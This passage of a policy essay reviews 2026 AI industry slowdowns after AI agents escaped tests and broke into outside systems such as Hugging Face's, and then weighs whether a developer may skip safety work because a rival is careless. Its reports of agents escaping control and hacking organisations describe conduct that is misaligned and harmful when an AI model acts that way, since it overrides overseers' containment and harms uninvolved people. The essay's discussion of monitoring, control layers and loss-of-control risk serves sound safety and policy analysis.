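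On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had gone further and paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said it did this to keep its monitoring, alignment and security ahead of its models' abilities.

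Axios reports that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required part of this, because the company had to slow down work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the rest. It called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* (Outlook Business) reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said everything the company was doing was meant to prevent something similar from happening again.

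OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, 27 days after the first warning about it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* described the suspended run as the one that would produce Astra, but the quick release suggests that the run was for a later model. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article by 刘 (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said that the company expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect releases further off. According to TechSpot, OpenAI never said when its slowdown began or when it would return to a normal pace, so nobody outside the company can work out how much time it gave up.

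OpenAI slowed down, holding back a large training run, while it was losing ground commercially. According to the Yicai article, its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. This suggests that pressure from a rival doesn't always keep a developer from slowing down.

There are less flattering explanations. Yicai quotes a suspicion that "paused for safety" could become a convenient excuse for a training run that was going badly, which outsiders could not distinguish from a real safety pause. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and a company that had just lost control of its agents had a reason to look cautious. These explanations fit the two-week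 pause better than the Astra restrictions, which followed a rule that OpenAI had adopted before any of this happened.

Some parts of the company did not stay restrained for long. Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki wrote that no AI developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On the same day, the company disclosed that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). Some agents escaped again later in September, and Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months.

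Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and he thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

### The September call to slow down

By then, the companies also faced pressure from inside. More than 1,000 people in the industry had signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

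On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to keep developing AI but to take enough time to make it safe. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did.

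Three of those rivals answered almost at once. The table uses Sharma's account.

| Who | Response | New promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier" | To admit evaluators with employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his idea that rivals should examine one another's models before release | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a body that would test models and might coordinate a slowdown | None |

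The only new promise concerned inspection. Nobody agreed to a particular speed, but inspection could make a later agreement on speed easier to keep, as the previous section explained.

Musk's position was weaker than his three words suggested. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to stop models from escaping tests or helping to build their successors, since both happen before release.

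### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control that each company is expected to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that keep it from hacking other systems unintentionally.
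2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from both.

The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but didn't sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common standards, which might later become law.

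The first two layers directly address OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on the July tests. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company in a hurry could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. This concern has a precedent in aviation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. The article argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves and that the competition in AI is even fiercer.

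It is also unclear how much of the Accord is new. AI companies already test their own models, and more than two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The Accord may matter more for signatories that had promised less.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had taken the more expensive step of postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, both for the model's alignment and for protecting its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it works. Amodei said that no actual or suspected safety incident had prompted the decision.

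Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it plans to check whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

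The transfers matter because these people would otherwise have been making models more capable. Anthropic is also trying the 14-day waiting period described in the previous section.

Anthropic accepted the delay without any promise from its rivals, in an industry where leads are short, but it was also ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader with a longer lead will choose more safety, and Anthropic's revised policy also links a longer lead to more safety. The delay therefore doesn't show what the company would do if it were level with OpenAI or behind it.

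On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI gives up nothing under this plan until its competitors accept it, so the proposal is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay. But a shared limit could slow the whole industry, as a common rule does in Gan's model, while one company's delay leaves the others free to continue.

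### What companies spend on safety

No public data reliably show whether AI developers spend less money or time on safety when competition increases. The few available figures each lack information needed for a comparison.

| Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers | How much of the company's computing it covers, and how much OpenAI spent on monitoring before |
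| OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to experts who spoke to Fortune | Staff time and the cost of delayed research |
| Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional people to safety projects | How many worked on safety already, and how long the others will stay |
| Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems | How serious they were, and how many remain |

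The first figure is the extra computing power needed for only the *inference*, or running of models, that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI said the amount varied a great deal. Some news reports turned it into a claim that monitoring needs 20% more computing power in general. The second figure is tiny for OpenAI, since even $15 million is about 0.2% of its reported revenue for one quarter.

A useful record would show how many hours of expert testing each model received, how much computing power went to safety, and how many known problems remained at release. It would have to cover many models, only some of which faced close competition. Researchers could then do for AI something like what Hill and Stein did for protein structures. Embedded evaluators might be able to collect these figures, if companies let them publish.

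Outsiders can currently verify little about how AI developers staff their safety work. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety. These accounts don't show whether more or fewer people are now assessing these risks.

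### Suspicions about motives

Many critics think calls for a slowdown serve the companies making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing an initial public offering.

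On June 4, Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in frontier model research and development, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). OpenAI announced its filing on the day that Altman and Pachocki published a similar proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The article also mentions skeptics who think both companies have financial reasons to delay going public because their computing costs are so high.

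The leading company gains if everyone stops where they are. That could explain Anthropic's support for a slowdown, but it explains OpenAI's support less well, because OpenAI was earning much less and trying to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would also prefer rules for everyone over a self-imposed delay. Anthropic gave something up with its six-week delay while its rivals were free to continue, and so did OpenAI with its August pause. Even so, a delay may partly serve as advertising, and investors may value a reputation for caution.

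Another suspicion is that large companies want safety rules that newcomers can't afford. Anthropic could pay for secure clusters and permanent evaluators more easily than a company with 50 employees could. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused his company of this, which economists call regulatory capture. The New York legislator Alex Bores has nearly the opposite worry. He says technology companies have often asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to work against it (quoted by Curi and colleagues). Lobbying records would be a better test of motives than essays, because the companies' lobbyists should be supporting strict laws if the aim is to shut out competitors, and opposing them if Bores is right.

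Neither suspicion, if true, would reduce the danger. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as seat belt makers do. But the suspicions are a reason to have someone else write the rule and check who follows it, which is Karpf's main point.

### Fear of losing to China

American officials have mostly opposed slowing down, citing competition with other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Trump suggested that "negative forces" were behind the executives' warnings and that the dangers they described wouldn't happen.

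Amodei shares part of this fear. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. These restrictions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so critics can see a commercial motive here too. But his plan allows for the possibility that negotiation might change China's behavior, which Bessent's statement treats as fixed.

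The government's conduct fits Amodei's view somewhat better. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says it also took steps to encourage further cooperation. China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation on AI and rejects the idea that governing AI is a contest, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). None of this shows that China would slow down if America did. Governments often promote cooperation while they race, and a hotline doesn't limit anyone's training runs. But until someone makes China a serious offer, it is hard to be certain that it would never agree.

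### Which company is the careless one?

The argument for cutting corners depends on the developer being more careful than its rival. The events of 2026 make that hard to claim with confidence when both are American companies. According to Hindustan Times, researchers at Anthropic at first took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that their approach was safer. Before the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Meta soon reported that one of its models had also hacked an outside system, after a testing company made a setup mistake.

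Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but thought the company was trying its best.

These are the judgments of a few people, and OpenAI's incident was worse than Anthropic's, so the companies may still differ in ways that matter. But the comparison needs to be right, because the developer in the first section's example could justify making its system somewhat less safe only if it believed its rival's was much less safe. If the rival's system is just as likely to be safe, the developer can't justify any reduction in safety.

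The 2026 incidents involved American developers, so they are weak evidence of how careful Chinese developers are. They are also irrelevant to the separate fear that a rival might have bad aims.

The argument also requires the leader to use its position to reduce the danger. Amodei thinks Anthropic already does this through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead. He stresses that a "race to the top" doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

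His evidence is mostly his own experience, but OpenAI did promise to admit embedded evaluators as soon as Anthropic had. A lead can also make rivals hurry. In September, one of OpenAI's models proved a result that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI began the experiment that led to the proof after seeing rumors that Anthropic had already solved the problem.

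Copying a rival's inspections also does far less than the fourth premise requires, which is stopping other companies' dangerous systems or protecting people from them. No AI developer has yet used a lead to stop such systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people from them, but OpenAI's lead produced the attackers at Hugging Face.

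## Whether a rival's carelessness justifies one's own

No AI developer has yet used its lead to stop a rival's dangerous system, but a future one might. The argument for cutting corners is strongest if the developer is more careful than its rival, the rival will build its system anyway, and whichever company finishes first determines the outcome for everyone. Even under these conditions, the argument holds only for some levels of risk.

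### When haste lowers the total risk

Let *w* be the chance that a careful developer arrives first, and *p* the chance that its system then causes a disaster. If the developer hurries, these become *w′* and *p′*. The rival's system causes a disaster with probability *r* if the rival arrives first. The total risk is then

- with full care: *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *r*
- with a corner cut: *w′* × *p′* + (1 − *w′*) × *r*

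so cutting the corner lowers the total only if

*w′* × (*r* − *p′*) > *w* × (*r* − *p*)

Each side of the comparison is the developer's chance of arriving first multiplied by how much safer its system is than the rival's. Hurrying raises that chance but shrinks the safety advantage.

Suppose a careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing before its rival, and its system would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the rival finishes first, the chance of a disaster is 30%. The total risk is therefore 22%. Hurrying raises the developer's own risk to 15%, which cuts its safety advantage over the rival from 20 percentage points to 15. Hurrying therefore lowers the total risk only if it raises the developer's chance of finishing first above 53.3%. If that chance rises to 60%, the total risk falls to 21%. If it rises only to 50%, the total risk increases to 22.5%, even though the rival's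 system is still twice as dangerous as the hurried one.

A more dangerous rival makes the condition easier to meet, but only if hurrying makes a real difference to who arrives first:

| Chance of arriving first after hurrying | Haste lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk is above |
|---|---|
| 42% | no figure is high enough |
| 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 25% |

In the top row, even a rival that was certain to cause a disaster wouldn't justify the cut.

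The formula also assumes the fourth premise, that the winner can prevent the danger from the loser's system. If both companies release their systems regardless of who finishes first, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 37% with full care and 40.5% with the corner cut. The developer's chance of finishing first no longer affects the risk, so cutting the corner only increases it.

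The sixth premise, that the developer has no safer way to keep its lead, is also hard to satisfy. In the example, cutting the corner raised the developer's chance of arriving first from 40% to 60% and lowered the total risk by one percentage point. Hiring more testers would lower the risk by the same amount if it raised that chance to just 45% without reducing safety. So would helping the rival reduce its risk from 30% to a little over 28%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends that countries share methods of alignment, since none of them gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could backfire if the same methods also helped the rival go faster, so the developer would have to choose what to share.

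In some cases, a rival's degree of recklessness doesn't affect whether a developer should cut corners. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a developer that can move effort gradually from safety to speed. If it matched its rival completely, it would have an even chance of winning but would be just as dangerous. Suppose its chance of winning and its risk both change at a constant rate as it moves toward that point. According to a correction in the post's comments, the developer should then move some effort to speed only if it starts with less than a 25% chance of winning. This threshold is the same whether the rival is slightly careless or very reckless, because matching a worse rival also means giving up more safety. A developer that starts with a 10% chance does best by going three eighths of the way, which raises its chance to 25% and preserves five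 eighths of its safety advantage.

### If the rival hurries too

So far the rival's risk has stayed at 30%. If the rival responds to the developer's haste by also cutting corners, and its risk rises to 35%, the developer's chance of arriving first has to exceed 65% to bring the total risk below the original 22%. A 60% chance, which was enough before, now leaves the total at 23%. If both companies hurry equally and the developer's chance stays at 40%, the total rises to 27%.

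A developer might reply that its rival would have cut those corners regardless. Then the total would have been 25% even with full care, and hurrying lowers it if the developer's chance exceeds 50%. The word "anyway" in the first premise therefore matters a great deal, because the developer needs a 65% chance if its own haste caused the extra danger and a 50% chance if it didn't, even though the rival is equally dangerous in both cases.

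### If the winners want different things

The developer may care who wins even if both systems are safe. Count a disaster as 0 and the developer's own safe success as 1, and let *b* be the value of a safe success by the rival. This table shows how high the developer's chance of arriving first must rise before haste improves the expected outcome:

| Value of the rival's safe success (*b*) | Rival's risk stays at 30% | Rival responds and its risk rises to 35% |
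|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the developer's) | 53.3% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 46.9% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 46.7% |
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The worse the rival's aims, the easier it is to defend haste. In the last row, which shows the highest level of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the rival's safety record no longer affects the answer.

The scale also depends on how bad a disaster would be. As the forum post points out, if unsafe AI would be enormously worse than a rival's victory, the difference between two safe victories hardly matters, and *b* is close to 1. Human extinction might be that much worse than many kinds of foreign dominance, though perhaps not that much worse than a permanent and very cruel tyranny.

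The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people exaggerate how much it matters who wins. If aligned AI produced thousands of years of progress in a few years, it would create enough wealth for any winner who wasn't a sadist to give everyone a good life. He thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that low standard. This is a guess about how people would behave with unlimited power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. But Alexander's main point doesn't require much optimism. He doubts that replacing one of these rulers with another is worth a lower chance of human survival.

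### Judging the rival and oneself

Small errors in the estimates can reverse the answer. In the case where hurrying raised the developer's chance to 60%, it lowered the total risk from 22% to 21%. If the hurried system's true risk is 17% rather than 15%, hurrying instead raises the total to 22.2%. If the rival's true risk is 20% rather than 30%, hurrying raises the total from 16% to 17%. Nobody can currently measure either risk that precisely for rare and catastrophic failures.

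Many of the people who estimate what a rival is doing also stand to gain from haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. It compares this with past cases in which groups with special access to information, and an interest in competitive policies, exaggerated foreign threats. It also quotes Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe the story, and it could be true even if they profit from it. But a developer should get its estimate of a rival from someone who doesn't benefit from what the estimate turns out to be.

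Developers may also overrate their own care. A company knows all its own precautions, but may know its rival mainly from incidents and rumors. Suppose two companies are equally careful, each with a 10% risk, but each thinks the other's risk is 30%. If both cut the same corner for that reason, the total risk rises from 10% to 15% and neither gets ahead. A company can guard against this by asking whether it would accept the same argument from its rival.

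Even without bias, the chance that someone takes a dangerous shortcut rises with the number of companies deciding separately. Suppose five companies each have a one in five chance of wrongly deciding that the same shortcut is safe enough. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one takes it. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious decision-maker determines the outcome for everybody.

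### Whether it is a race at all

The argument also depends on the first to arrive gaining a lasting advantage. Alexander points out that nobody won a lasting victory in electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors got rich, but all developed countries soon had the technology. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

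The exception would be a *fast takeoff*, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But developers would have almost no time to correct a system before it became far more powerful, so alignment would matter most in this case. Alexander criticizes people who treat AI as just another technology when someone asks about alignment, but as a race they must win when someone proposes a delay.

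He wrote that he was skeptical of a fast takeoff, partly because a shortage of computing power might prevent one. AI now does much more of the work of building its successors, as the OpenAI research figures from September 2026 showed, so his doubts are less reassuring. This change strengthens the case that arriving first matters, but it also makes skipping safety work more dangerous.

A smaller advantage might still be worth having. Alexander accepts that a better AI could decide a badly timed war, and a company can make a lot of money from a lead of a few months. In the formula, though, these benefits count only if they reduce the danger to the public.

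### Racing for superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, extend this criticism to governments. They accept the two main assumptions of those who want the United States to race for superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks). These are that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

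The first danger is war. To give a decisive advantage, superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for other countries to keep up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. A rival that understood this would see the American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

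- The rival doesn't realize what superintelligence can do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. That would be very hard with such large buildings and such heavy use of electricity.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

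Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. A sudden jump in ability gives researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still work, and a system that could defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. The third danger is that a country racing to protect democracy might lose its own in a coup. Even if the system obeys, whoever controls it would have as great an advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

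Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a *trust dilemma*, their name for a coordination problem like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. But if racing alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. People who think American dominance would be safe and good for the world may well believe the true figure is closer to 12 than to 2.

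The war argument is the easiest to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that countries are unlikely to attack a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. A government could also race for a large but not decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that other countries could then keep roughly level, which would reduce the need to race. Their points about control and concentrated power don't depend on anyone starting a war, and apply to companies as well as countries.

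They admit that a government that doesn't trust its rival may still build superintelligence. Suppose American officials think that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also think that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

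If China would also lose control one time in ten, the risk for humanity as a whole is 2% when the United States holds back and 10% when it builds. Building can therefore protect a government's interests while making the world five times as likely to lose control of AI. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity if the first atomic test destroyed the atmosphere. They think mutual restraint also serves each country's own interest, so they don't ask governments to be so selfless.

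### The case for getting ahead

The best reply is that a leader can use its extra time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He said the United States could give up part of its lead to work on alignment when AI began improving very quickly, and could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

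A company would have a strong argument for hurrying while the danger is low if it used the time saved to make a more dangerous model safer later. Suppose it skips three months of tests on a weak model, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If it later spends those three months on a much more powerful model and reduces that model's risk by five percentage points, it has made the world safer overall.

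For the plan to work, the company must judge correctly that the early model is nearly harmless, keep the time it saves, and actually slow down later. Rivals that learn from the leader's models may erase much of the lead before then. Slowing down is hardest when a model is powerful enough to earn enormous profits or win a war. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a little of its lead, but six weeks is far less than the delay in this example.

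*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises similar doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan for governments. He seems to assume that China won't start a war to stop the United States, and that Washington will treat safety as an important goal once it is ahead. The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but, according to the paper, has shown little concern about alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan gives a good reason to value a lead, but a much weaker reason to cut corners to get one before anybody has committed to using it for safety.

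### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if haste would lower the total risk, the developer is still responsible for any harm its own system may do. People in this position often say that somebody else would have done the same. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 response to this defense. In one example, a chemist considers a job making chemical weapons, knowing that another chemist will otherwise take it. Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought that people often overlook the difference they make.

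Glover imagined 100 bandits robbing 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit takes, but they all lose their lunch. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a fair share of the harm, which is one whole lunch. By that reasoning, if 100 companies each weaken an industry's standards by an amount too small to measure, each is responsible for a share of the total harm.

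Glover also described spirals, in which one person's choice influences the next. A party that loses a few voters looks less likely to win, so it loses more of them. Similarly, a company that drops a test may make it easier for a rival to drop one.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) defends a limited version of the argument that someone else would cause the harm anyway. He imagines Sophie, who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, her decision leaves nobody worse off, and her donations help others. MacAskill thinks well-informed victims of climate change would want her to take the job.

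This reasoning can justify taking part in an AI race. In the worked example, if the careful developer dropped out and left the rival to win, the total risk would be 30%. By competing with full care, it lowers the risk to 22%. But if the developer then skips tests on its own system, it can't say that somebody else would have skipped them. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who managed factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. An AI developer that followed his example would take more care than whoever would have replaced it, even if this slowed it down.

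MacAskill's analysis also suggests that a small reduction in total risk may not be enough. When hurrying lowers the total from 22% to 21%, the chance that the developer itself causes a disaster rises from 4% to 9%, and the chance that the rival does falls from 18% to 12%. The developer adds five percentage points of risk to remove six. Many people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one of the same size. MacAskill notes that on this view it seems wrong to bomb a factory if the attack would kill 100 civilians and save 101. Anyone who thinks causing a harm is more than 1.2 times as bad as failing to prevent one would also reject the developer's trade.

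The comparison with a single replacement may be too simple. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, points out that replacement sets off a chain, since the person who takes your job leaves another for somebody else to fill. If a careful AI company closed, its researchers, customers and computing power would go to several competitors, and the effect on safety would depend on which ones. MacAskill adds that people who take a morally doubtful job for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. A developer that joins the AI race intending to be the careful one faces the same risk.

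### What competition excuses

In business, people may do things to a competitor that would be unkind to a neighbor, such as taking away most of its customers. The philosopher Joseph Heath explains in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that this can be acceptable because competition can produce benefits for everyone else that outweigh the competitors' losses. For example, when two shops cut their prices, both earn less, but their customers gain.

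The permission therefore covers only the kinds of competition that produce such benefits. Athletes may train harder than their rivals, but they may not take dangerous drugs or send someone to injure an opponent. Heath says competition provides "a set of highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations". He adds that a good athlete doesn't treat an opponent's dirty play as permission to play dirty, even if she loses as a result.

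Heath's example from Hungary resembles cutting corners on AI safety. In 1994, soon after the country privatized food production, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to paprika. Manufacturers had been improving its color with ground-up old paint, much of it lead-based. Customers couldn't see the difference, and honest manufacturers were under pressure to do the same. Customers also can't see whether an AI company has skipped its tests for rare catastrophic failures. By Heath's standard, a company that gains speed this way is exploiting their ignorance, and competition doesn't excuse it. *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of a later book by Heath in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly treats exploiting the market's imperfections as the wrong, rather than seeking profit.

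Some philosophers think Heath is still too lenient. Endörfer and Larue object in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that his later theory permits significant harms even when markets work perfectly. In *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, Baily (2024) argues that competition has no separate morality and that ordinary moral rules can allow competitive behavior. If Baily is right, an AI developer has to justify skipping a test by the same standards as anyone else who puts people in danger.

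The comparison with sport is limited because an honest athlete who loses doesn't endanger the spectators, whereas millions of people might suffer if a careful AI developer loses to a reckless one. Heath's argument shows that a developer can't excuse cutting corners just by pointing to competition or a rival's bad behavior. It doesn't settle what the developer should do if cutting a corner really would make everyone safer.

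### Risk without consent

The people endangered by careless AI development have usually not agreed to the risk. A customer may accept some risk by signing up for an AI agent, but in 2026 escaped agents broke into the systems of organizations that had accepted none. Heath discusses Arthur Applbaum's work on when the rules of a game can excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum warns that expecting something isn't the same as agreeing to it, especially for people with no good alternative. A person buying a used car may expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but the dealer still has no right to lie. Most people may likewise expect AI companies to race, but they can't move to a world where nobody is building AI.

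Consent can't be an absolute requirement, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. A developer could also argue that people are in danger whatever it does and would choose the smaller danger. This argument applies MacAskill's test of what well-informed victims would want. The test works best for a disaster that would affect everybody equally, because if haste lowers the risk from 22% to 21%, each person is slightly safer.

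The test is harder to pass when the harm falls on particular people. If cutting corners makes a developer's invoice-paying agent more likely to send money to the wrong account, the developer is protecting its rival's customers by putting its own at greater risk. Its own customers have a reason to object even if the total risk falls.

A developer that thinks people would accept its reasoning could ask them, or at least give its estimates to someone who represents them, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, before skipping the tests. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight like that of medicines. Those adults are unlikely to want companies to decide alone whether to skip tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes public input much harder, because the work has to be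 fast and secret.

Glover noticed that people might do terrible things if they believed that harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, because they would persuade themselves that whatever they wanted to do made no difference. One solution is to let only a few people know the principle. An AI developer that skips tests because a rival is careless faces a similar choice. If it announces its reasoning, its rivals can use the same excuse, and the risk from their systems rises. If it keeps the decision secret, the people in danger cannot object.

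### Being right and being excused

Greene's charge of selfishness concerns the developer's motives. It fits a company that skips tests to protect its profits, and it fits the government in Katzke and Futerman's example if that government considers only its own power. It doesn't fit a case where haste lowers the danger to everyone. A company may also want the money in that case, but its selfish motive wouldn't make the public less safe.

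Good motives don't make the act right either. If the developer hurries because it sincerely wants to protect the world, but this raises the total risk from 22% to 27%, it has done the wrong thing. It may still have an *excuse*, which is a reason to blame it less for a wrong act, but it lacks a *justification*, which would show that the act was right.

An honest mistake can be an excuse if the developer took reasonable steps to avoid it. Suppose a company has good evidence that a reckless rival will launch within weeks. Before skipping safety tests, it asks outside experts to check its estimates, looks for a safer way to stay ahead and tells its regulator what it plans to do. If the rival turns out to have been careful after all, the company was wrong to skip the tests but deserves less blame than one that relied on a rumor.

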